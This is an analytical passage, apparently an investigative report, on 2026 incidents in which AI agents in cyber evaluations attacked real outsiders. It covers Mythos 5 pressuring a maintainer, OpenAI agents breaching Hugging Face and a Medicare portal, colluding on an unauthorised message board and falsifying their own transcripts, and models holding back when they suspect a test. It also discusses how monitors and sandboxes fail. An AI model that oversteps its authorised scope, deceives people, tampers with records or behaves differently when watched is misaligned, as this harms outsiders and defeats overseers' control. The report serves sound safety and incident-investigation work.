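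A model with a low attack rate may also still be willing to attack. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but this was mainly because of practical obstacles, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might have overcome them. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 had also attempted to cheat in 11.4 per cent of its runs in the capture-the-flag study, so its zero rate in the simulation doesn't mean it generally followed the rules.

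Anthropic's low recent rates are hard to interpret for a different reason. Models that suspect they are in an alignment test generally do not attack, and Anthropic's later models suspected this much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 considered the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45 per cent of the time when researchers asked afterwards. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved than Mythos 5 or just better at recognising alignment tests.

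## How far can a behaviour be put down to the model and not to the test?

In AISI's July 2026 test, Mythos 5 went out of scope much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But the test had faults, which may not have affected both models equally. Later experiments provide better evidence about Mythos 5. Researchers edited what the model had been told about its situation, and it reliably stopped attacking only when the evidence or the instructions became very hard to misread.

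### Counting runs instead of actions

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions. Counting actions makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because actions within a run are connected. An agent that has created a false identity, for example, will probably use it again. It is safer to count runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
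| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10 to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0 to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |

If every run were independent, a two-sided Fisher's exact test comparing Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol would give a p-value of about 0.02. There is no such evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved worse than the other five models. The behaviour appeared in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs and in none of the other models' 44, which gives a p-value of 0.44 on the same test.

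The other five models had no incidents, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went out of scope in 21 per cent of runs would have about a 12 per cent chance of completing nine runs without an incident (0.79 to the ninth power). One of the five could therefore have had that rate, but it is very unlikely that all five did, because the chance of no incidents in their 44 runs would then be about 1 in 30,000. For a single model with no incidents in nine runs, the confidence interval for the rate goes up to 34 per cent.

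### Faults in the July test

The runs were not independent. Later agents used accounts and other material that an earlier one had left in public, so one bad run could cause others. If two of Mythos 5's nine bad runs happened only for this reason, counting them as clean would raise the p-value to 0.07. But GPT-5.6 Sol's only bad run may have had the same cause, since it used a credential that another company's agent had left behind. Counting only that run as clean would lower the p-value to about 0.003. The strength of the evidence depends on what each agent would have done without the leftover material, and we can't tell that from the counts.

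A second fault was a misconfigured prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI's incident report doesn't give the number of runs affected or their split between the models. A reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* says that some runs on the harder of the two ranges had received the easier one's instructions. If that is right, a model with more runs on the harder range would probably have had more faulty prompts.

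An uneven split of faulty prompts could make two models that behave identically look very different. Suppose that every model went out of scope in 40 per cent of runs with a faulty prompt and in no other runs. If 22 of Mythos 5's runs and three of GPT-5.6 Sol's had the fault, the expected number of bad runs would be about nine for Mythos 5 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is what AISI observed.

This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI reports that some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. It may still explain part of the gap. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive solutions.

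The third problem, the lack of any rule about using the internet, affected every model. The general instructions, which Järviniemi and colleagues published, also encouraged persistence: "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

Schneier, who writes about security, read the prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. This is a fair reading of GPT-5.6 Sol's use of outside services. It is harder to accept for Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project, because the instructions named the networks the agent could attack and the project was not on any of them.

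An omission that is the same for every model can't by itself create a difference between them, but it may affect some models more than others. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence about scope in their simulation, GPT-6 Astra's attack rate fell by 44 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the main results. They measured this on the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often, so the drop is probably larger than the sentence's usual effect. Even so, a tester who gave the sentence to one model and not to another could easily reverse their order.

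### What else goes under a model's name

A result for "Mythos 5" applies to one checkpoint of the model, in one scaffold, with certain safeguards on or off. Any of these can affect how the model behaves.

One of the incidents Anthropic found in its own testing involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The company has studied it less closely than the others, partly because it trained the checkpoint on a significantly different mix of exercises. The released version of Opus 4.6 may have behaved differently.

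A scaffold can influence an agent through what it keeps from earlier in a run. When the record of AISI's most serious July run grew too long, the scaffold had Mythos 5 summarise it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the summary called real people "personas" and described parts of the real internet as simulated. The model then continued from this summary, which presented its earlier mistake as fact. For their experiments, the researchers replaced these words with neutral ones and Mythos 5 still attacked, so the wording may have contributed to the original incident but wasn't necessary for the model to attack.

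Souly and colleagues also tried scenarios that didn't start from a summary, and GPT-6 Astra still went out of scope, in a wider variety of ways. Souly and colleagues had selected these scenarios for high rates of bad behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results show that the model can go out of scope without a summary, but not how much a summary contributes.

A scaffold may also leave an agent no good way to stop. Anthropic reports that the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. If one model's scaffold lets it give up and another's doesn't, a comparison of the models' persistence partly measures the difference between the scaffolds.

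Safeguards are another part of the configuration. AISI and Anthropic both tested with cyber classifiers off, but Anthropic's models kept their safety training. The company sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Comparing one developer's helpful-only model with another's ordinary one would be meaningless as a test of propensity. A developer can also sell one underlying model under two names, with stricter filters on one. A finding about the model's inclinations would then apply to both products, but a finding about which actions get past the filters might apply to only one. Anthropic estimates that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the company's three main incidents.

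AISI's later simulation used the same scenarios for all eight models, but the set-up still differed in some ways. Järviniemi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at a lower reasoning setting than the others. Opus 4.8 produced so much reasoning that it reached its million-token limit in 153 of 200 runs, while most models never reached theirs. Claude Opus 5 simulated the outside world for every model, including itself, and also graded the transcripts. It may have produced a more convincing simulation for some models than for others, or interpreted some models' reasoning better.

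These differences are too small to explain the largest gaps. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Several runs used the same scenario, so they weren't fully independent, but even if each of the 100 scenarios counted only once per model, the p-value would be below 0.001. The gap between Opus 4.8 at 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7 per cent is so small that chance or these differences could explain it.

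### Did the agent think it was in a test?

An agent might attack a real person because it mistakes them for part of an exercise. Testers would then have to ask whether the mistake was reasonable, and their own instructions might be to blame.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) explained that the prompts had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when in fact it was online. Hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target was no clear sign that something was wrong. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated.

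By September, Anthropic had largely withdrawn this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them. Its researchers had since edited the evidence in the transcripts and rerun the models from various points. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

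The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command on its own, without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely to take the output as evidence of a real system. The model had the same information during the task but tended to interpret it differently.

AISI's replay of its own incident gave a similar result. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of 25 attacks. The further an attack progressed, the more often the model answered that the project's maintainer was simulated. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 judge whether anything new in each run linked the maintainer to the test. Opus 5 found evidence against a link in 18 runs, evidence for a link in one run, and no evidence either way in the other six.

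Mythos 5 also made the same odd mistake in both testers' environments. In Anthropic's incident, it took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that the environment was staged, although 2026 was the correct year. It gave the same argument in some of its answers to AISI's researchers. Because the two environments were unrelated, the mistake is more likely to come from the model than from either test.

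A model's written reasoning can prove that it considered a possibility. Early in the Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real, so it had considered that it might do harm. But the reasoning can't prove that the model went ahead because of the excuse it gave. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so its statements partly depend on its supposed audience. Studies of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

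Missing reasoning is even weaker evidence of a model's intent. The Decoder reports that in AISI's cheating study, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent. A tester who judged intent from reasoning alone would be comparing how much the models write rather than their intent.

Simulations avoid the danger to outsiders but make a model's awareness of being tested harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent and the other models in under 10 per cent. Astra may have attacked more freely as a result, while the later Anthropic models may have held back because they suspected a test of their alignment. The published rates may therefore be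 too high for Astra and too low for Anthropic's newer models, and both errors would distort a comparison between the two companies.

Models also claim to be in a simulation when they are not being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for how often this happened during real use inside the company.

### Do models keep the same order from one test to the next?

If a tendency belongs to a model, it should show up in more than one test. The table compares models that appeared in several tests. A dash means the studies give no separate rate for that model.

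| Model | Cheating on short tasks (AISI) | Live internet, July (AISI) | Simulated attacks (AISI) | Developer's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | – | 21% | 60% | about 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 3% | 7% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 1% | about 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 0.3% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | – | 0% | – |

The figures in the last column come from two different tests and can't be compared with each other. Anthropic's test is a simulated hacking task that can't be solved within its stated scope, and Anthropic counted how often each model was willing to do something severely harmful. OpenAI's test measures how often a model went beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, reports OpenAI's figures.

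Mythos 5 had the highest rate in every test in the table that included it, and it also attacked most consistently in AISI's replay of the July incident. This is the most stable result in the comparisons, but the tests were not independent of one another. AISI and Anthropic built their simulations after the summer's incidents and modelled them partly on what Mythos 5 had done. GPT-5.4 might have had the highest rate in a simulation built around the shortcuts it took on AISI's short tasks. Anthropic's report that Mythos 5 was also an outlier on tests of the underlying habits, such as recklessness and biased reasoning, gives the result some broader support.

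For the other models, the ranking depends heavily on the test. AISI found that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found that Astra was far better at staying within its authorised target. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were near zero in AISI's scenarios and about 30 per cent in Anthropic's. Anthropic says these models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and it doubts how far the result would apply in the real world.

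Training may also explain why a model does well on one test and badly on a similar one. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, was not reassured when several kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to almost nothing in Astra. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes him as suspecting "whack-a-mole", in which a developer removes specific bad behaviours without changing the drives behind them. If so, a model that never misbehaves on one test might still misbehave on another that the developer had not prepared for. AISI's result for Astra is consistent with this suspicion, but Astra's awareness of the simulation could also explain it.

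### The incidents in Irregular's tests

Anthropic's own incidents all happened in tests built by one partner, the private tester Irregular. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs. In four of those runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation while attempting the same exercise. The review had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, a single run from January with an early version of Opus 4.6.

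Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one in five of AISI's runs. These rates can't show that Claude behaves thousands of times better in Anthropic's tests, because they come from different kinds of runs and count different actions. Most of the reviewed runs probably gave an agent little reason to look for a way out, whereas AISI had set a very hard task and left the internet open on purpose. AISI also counted milder actions than break-ins.

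Models from different companies made the same mistake in Irregular's tests. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with an exercise's fictional target, as did the OpenAI model that broke into a real website. OpenAI says that Irregular told it of related incidents involving other developers in the same testing environment. The fact that models with different training made the same mistake suggests that the test may have contributed to it.

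Meta and Google disclosed incidents too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a Meta notice about an outside tester's cyber evaluation of its model Muse Spark 1.1, and a report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. They take the spread across companies as a sign that the problem affects many developers' models. The spread could also have a simpler explanation, which is that developers use similar tests with similar faults, sometimes from the same supplier. Järviniemi and colleagues don't say who built the tests in the Meta and Google cases, so these two incidents can't show which explanation is right.

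*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a paper on these incidents, argues that the test environment is "part of the threat model, not neutral test apparatus". If the testers don't reliably enforce the boundary, an agent may have no practical way to tell a simulated target from a real one. The paper also does not treat the developers' reports as settled evidence of cause. That caution is justified, because developers have an interest in blaming the environment and testing companies in blaming the model.

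The test environment does not fully explain the behaviour, because models reacted differently to the same kind of fault. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Similar edits had hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour. The missing information about scope therefore seems to have mattered much more for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5.

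The third model, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. In July, Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models behaved better, but cautioned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck, which a single run could not have shown.

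Mythos 5 also behaved similarly under different conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that it had internet access by mistake in Irregular's test and by design in AISI's. The prompt in Irregular's test had wrongly told it that it was offline. In both tests, it tried to get malicious code into software that strangers might install. Together with the edited reruns, this is good evidence that the tendency comes from the model, although both tests gave it a hard hacking challenge with its classifiers off.

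It is less clear whether a particular training decision caused the tendency. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. Anthropic, which can see the training data, found examples of biased reasoning there but no increase as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. But it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, so developers can influence the behaviour even without knowing what produced it.

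### A test that would separate the causes

To separate these causes, testers would have to vary them deliberately. In a crossed design, they would run every model under every combination of conditions, such as sound or faulty instructions, with or without an explicit rule about the internet.

Suppose that with sound instructions, Model A and Model B each go out of scope in 5 per cent of runs. With faulty instructions, Model A does so in 40 per cent and Model B in 10 per cent. The fault raises the rate for both models, but much more for Model A. A test with only faulty instructions would make Model A look reckless in general, and one with only sound instructions would show no difference between the models. The July counts combine runs with sound and faulty instructions.

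Each run would also have to start from a clean copy of the environment and give the agent no way to contact agents in other runs. Testers would need to run each model the same number of times on each range, in random order. They should repeat at least part of the test with a second scaffold, in case the first suits one model badly.

Testers need to define an out-of-scope action before they see the results. In July, AISI's staff catalogued the actions after discovering the incident. They counted both GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised use of outside services and Mythos 5's attempts to deceive people. That definition is reasonable, but if it had covered only deceiving or attacking outsiders, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have had no out-of-scope runs. Testers could set several levels of severity in advance and have people grade a sample of transcripts without knowing which model produced them.

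Such a test would need many more runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 21 and 3 per cent, testers would need about 60 independent runs per model, or nearly 190 if the rates were 21 and 10 per cent. Running seven models 60 times under each of four combinations of conditions would take 1,680 runs, compared with AISI's 122. This would cost about $143,000 at AISI's estimate of $85 for a long run with Claude Opus 4.6. A government institute could afford that, but it is a lot to spend on one question.

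The replay by Järviniemi and colleagues comes closest to this design. They gave ten models nine amounts of evidence that the target was real, with 25 isolated runs at each level, and the models continued the attack in 42 per cent of all runs. But every run started from the same Mythos 5 transcript. A fairer version would start from many transcripts, including some from OpenAI's models.

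## How is an agent's action on a real system traced to its model and developer?

Tracing an agent usually means matching the records of the organisation it attacked with those of its developer or tester. The attacked organisation can see addresses, accounts and requests, but not which model the agent was running on. The developer or tester has transcripts that identify the model, but may not know that the agent reached a real system. In two of the best-documented cases of 2026, the attacks on Hugging Face and on an Australian government health portal, the victims learned who was responsible only after OpenAI examined its own records.

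### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents, based on more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model the agents used. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without safeguards.

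The accounts and addresses used in the attack would have led an investigator to people who had nothing to do with it. The agents had used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and had worked partly from a computer that another company's customer was renting.

Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried using commercial language models to help read the logs, but they blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The company says that with the model's help, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

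### How the two companies matched their records

OpenAI had information that Hugging Face lacked, but did not connect it to the attack until 20 July. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that are exchanging messages without permission. They decide not to stop the test. | The attack has not begun. |
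| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of an internal software store. OpenAI takes it offline and resumes hacking tests two days later. | The attack has not begun. |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI does not notice that its agents are attacking another company. | Agents break into its internal systems. |
| 16 July | OpenAI has not linked its agents to the attack. | It announces the attack but does not know which model was behind it. |
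| 17 July | It contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. | It still does not know who was responsible. |
| 19 July | A new alert shows agents misbehaving inside OpenAI's systems. Nothing yet suggests a link to Hugging Face. | It still does not know who was responsible. |
| 20 July | It finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company, and gets in touch. | It confirms that it has already replaced two of them. |
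| 21 July | It announces that its models were involved. | Its chief executive says he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. |

The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because two unrelated attackers could have stolen the same ones. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that the agents had used to store files. Together, these made a coincidence very unlikely.

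After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI had traced the earlier activity to an ExploitGym test, so it could link an action to a test when it looked, but it failed to recognise how serious the activity was. An internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, yet the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand what the messages meant in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Mint reports that OpenAI said in August that its safety teams should receive alerts within 30 minutes of worrying activity being detected.

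### What METR could reconstruct

OpenAI then let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices examining its records. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

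The researchers worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, however, the set contained only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

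About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased internal model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models. These percentages don't show which model was more likely to attack, because they also depend on how many agents OpenAI had launched on each model.

The transcripts also changed the explanation for the attack. Hugging Face had worked mainly from logs. Its detailed timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), described a single agent trying to steal the test's solutions. METR could read the agents' reasoning and found that hundreds of them had taken part, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Investigators can get a good account of an attacker's actions from logs and still have to guess at the reason for them.

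Even with this much access, METR could not be sure exactly when each action happened. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate those. It checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Because hundreds of agents were working at once, a small error could put their actions in the wrong order.

Some agents had also tampered with the evidence. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' own actions, all of them small and easy to spot. METR found no case in which an agent had successfully deleted or rewritten older records, but it could not rule this out. Agents had gained administrator access to the relevant systems by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until the next day.

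Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers therefore relied heavily on agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and it took some time for anyone to notice that they had left out a large amount of data. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have detected lies.

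The researchers couldn't question or rerun the main internal model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its editing, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigation is still the most detailed outside account of the attack, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout.

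### The Australian health portal

The Australian government did not know that it had an intrusion to trace. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

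After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other misbehaviour by its models. It found the Medicare breach during this search, and its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email. The government announced the breach on 24 September.

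The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. The company attributed the delay after recording it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the wait and the use of a public inbox. But the government's systems had not detected the breach either, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

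Without the email, Services Australia would have had little evidence for tracing the agent. The agent had not needed a private account or password, so there was no account holder to question. Even after the email, finding the weakness in the portal did not prove that OpenAI's agent had used it. To confirm this independently, investigators would have to match the portal's June logs with OpenAI's records. OpenAI had offered to supply supporting evidence.

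The two sides can also see the same event differently. In September, the deputy prime minister said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The documents tabled in November show that the agent had tried to get non-public data from the institute. A failed attempt can look like ordinary traffic to the website's owner, while the agent's transcript may show what it was trying to do.

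### From a log entry to a run

Suppose a company's logs show that someone opened a private file at 14:03 from a certain IP address. The company suspects an AI agent and asks a developer to check. The developer searches its network logs for a test machine that connected to the company's system at that time, then finds the run that was using it. The run's transcript should contain the command that opened the file, and its settings should identify the model and checkpoint. If the time, machine and command all match the company's logs, the developer can be fairly sure that its agent was responsible.

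Tracing an action is much easier when the suspicious traffic comes directly from the tester's own machine, as it did in AISI's July test. If an agent works through someone else's computer, the developer's logs may record only a connection to that computer. Hugging Face got round this by recovering some of the agents' logs from the outside machine they had used. It rebuilt about 17,600 actions and matched them with its own records.

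Shared credentials make it harder to identify the run responsible for an action. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the internal software store, so an entry under that login showed that one of them had acted, but not which one. OpenAI stopped giving new tests the shared login in early July, after agents had taken over the store.

Agents from two developers can even use the same account. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol used the credential left by another company's agent, so the service that had issued it could have recorded the two agents as one user.

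When agents divide up the work, it is also unclear what investigators should trace. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent running on the internal model found 14 users' credentials and posted them for others to use. In another case, a GPT-5.6 agent took a credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. That run's transcript shows which agent read the data, but a different transcript, possibly from a different model, records the theft of the credential.

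Earlier runs can affect what later agents are able to do. On 19 July, agents using another internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. An investigator who looked only at the later runs would miss what made that access possible.

### AISI's search of older transcripts

A developer or tester can also start from its transcripts and look for victims, as OpenAI did in the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. AISI began a similar search after its July incident. iTnews reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts from past evaluations, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed. The article does not give the scan's findings.

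Such a search can uncover a breach that the victim never noticed, but only if the tester still has the transcript and includes it in the search. Anthropic's first review of its own runs left out some transcripts. The search must also distinguish attacks on outsiders from attacks on the test's own targets.

### What investigators should ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), written before most of these incidents happened, recommends that developers and the organisations that deploy agents keep three kinds of information for investigators and provide it on request. Activity logs include the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning and records such as its browser history. System documentation covers matters such as training and the scaffold, and investigators may also need access to the system itself. Information about tools shows which tools the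 agent could use and whether any were faulty or insecure.

Investigators would use this information to look for causes in how people built the agent, in its task or surroundings, and in mistakes in its own reasoning. All three fit the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way, which gave many agents a reason to look for another route. The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they kept looking for a way to fool it even after they had worked out how to produce the correct answers and could have submitted them.

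The Decoder summarises a similar list of questions from METR. They include which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, whether a particular part of training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Ezell and colleagues argue that public incident databases can't replace this kind of access, because companies contribute voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. Keeping the records also matters, since OpenAI could find the June breach in August only because it still had evidence of what the agent had done. But the framework helps only once investigators know which company to ask, and Hugging Face didn't know that on 16 July.

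### Labelling agents

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's requests that would name the company running the agent and include a code for the run. A victim who found the label in its logs could send the code to the company, which would look up the transcript. The label would need a digital signature that outsiders could check, or an attacker could put another company's name on its own requests.

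An agent acting out of scope may not carry a label. If the agent has to add the label itself, it can leave it off. The developer's network could add it automatically, but only to traffic that leaves by the intended route. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by an unintended route, using other people's accounts and computers, so a label might have been lost on the way.

An identifier might have worked better in Australia, where the agent was doing ordinary research on the internet. Services Australia would still have had to notice the breach, or at least search its logs for labelled requests. A missing label would prove little, since the request could have come from a person, a developer's agent that had got out by another route, or an open-weight model whose user had never added a label.

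## How realistic can a test be without putting outsiders at risk?

Testers can build a demanding hacking test without connecting it to the internet. It is much harder to imitate the rest of the online world, especially the people an attacker might try to deceive. After the incidents of summer 2026, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all tightened agents' access to the live internet, accepting less realistic tests to better protect outsiders.

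### What each choice costs

Human attackers use the internet throughout an attack to download tools, read about newly discovered weaknesses and write to people who might let them in. An agent in a test without internet access can't do any of this, so its score may understate what the same model could do for a criminal.

An open test puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. When a company hires experts to attack its own systems, the two sides agree on the targets, the systems to leave alone and the conditions for stopping. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive in AISI's July test had made no such agreement.

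Open access can also make a test less accurate. Agents may find a published solution, and some in AISI's cheating study searched for one. Websites change, so two models tested a month apart don't face the same internet. Agents can leave material online that later agents pick up, as they did in July. A tester comparing several developers' models therefore has some reason to prefer a closed test even when no outsider is in danger.

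### Four levels of openness

| Set-up | What it measures well | What it misses | Main danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully offline | Skill at attacking the machines provided | Use of online tools and information, contact with people | A fault connects the test to the internet |
| Cached or simulated web | Searching, browsing and using websites | Pages nobody copied or built, replies from real people | A fault connects the test to the internet |
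| Short list of permitted sites | Use of approved tools and current information | Everything off the list | An agent does harm through a permitted site |
| Open internet with live monitoring | Use of anything an attacker could reach | Behaviour under identical conditions, because the internet changes | The monitor misses a harmful action or reacts too late |

In a fully offline test, the agent works in a sandbox and the testers install its tools beforehand, so they have to guess which tools it will need. They also have to make sure that the sandbox really is offline, which Irregular failed to do in the tests that led to several break-ins. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on those incidents, Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in a single test scenario. The commentary recommends that testers record the exact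 configuration of every run, so that they can work out later which runs a fault affected.

A cached web gives the agent stored copies of real pages to search and read, but these can't respond properly when the agent opens an account or sends a message. A simulated website can, if someone has built the response. *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how Google made thousands of simulated websites to test a browsing agent for Chrome. Every run starts from the same clean copy, so one agent can't affect the next. But Google was testing everyday browsing. Hackers look for things a website's builders never thought of, and a simulated site may not contain them.

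A tester can block every outgoing connection except those to a short list of permitted sites. OpenAI described this approach for its own research systems in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, well before the 2026 incidents. In a hacking test, the list might include sites for downloading software, but many of these also let visitors post. GitHub, an obvious candidate for the list, is where Mythos 5 put pressure on the maintainer. The tester would therefore have to control what agents do on each site, for example by allowing downloads but not new accounts or comments.

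Open access with live monitoring comes closest to an attacker's conditions, but it is hard to monitor an agent that is supposed to attack. The monitor must distinguish an attack on the test network from one on a stranger, and it must act quickly. AISI's alarm in July went off only after data had left a test machine. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

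Even a good monitor would let some actions through. In July, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include about 82 such runs, and a monitor that stopped 95 per cent of them would miss about four. False alarms would also end legitimate attempts, so a model whose style of working set off more of them would get a lower score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

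### Why AISI left the internet open

AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a real attacker would. It said that open access and disabled filters were common practice in tests of advanced models. But it already had detailed network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where agents had more reason to attack something than in most other tests.

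AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models. It admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had also seen no clear need to tell alignment-trained models to leave real people alone.

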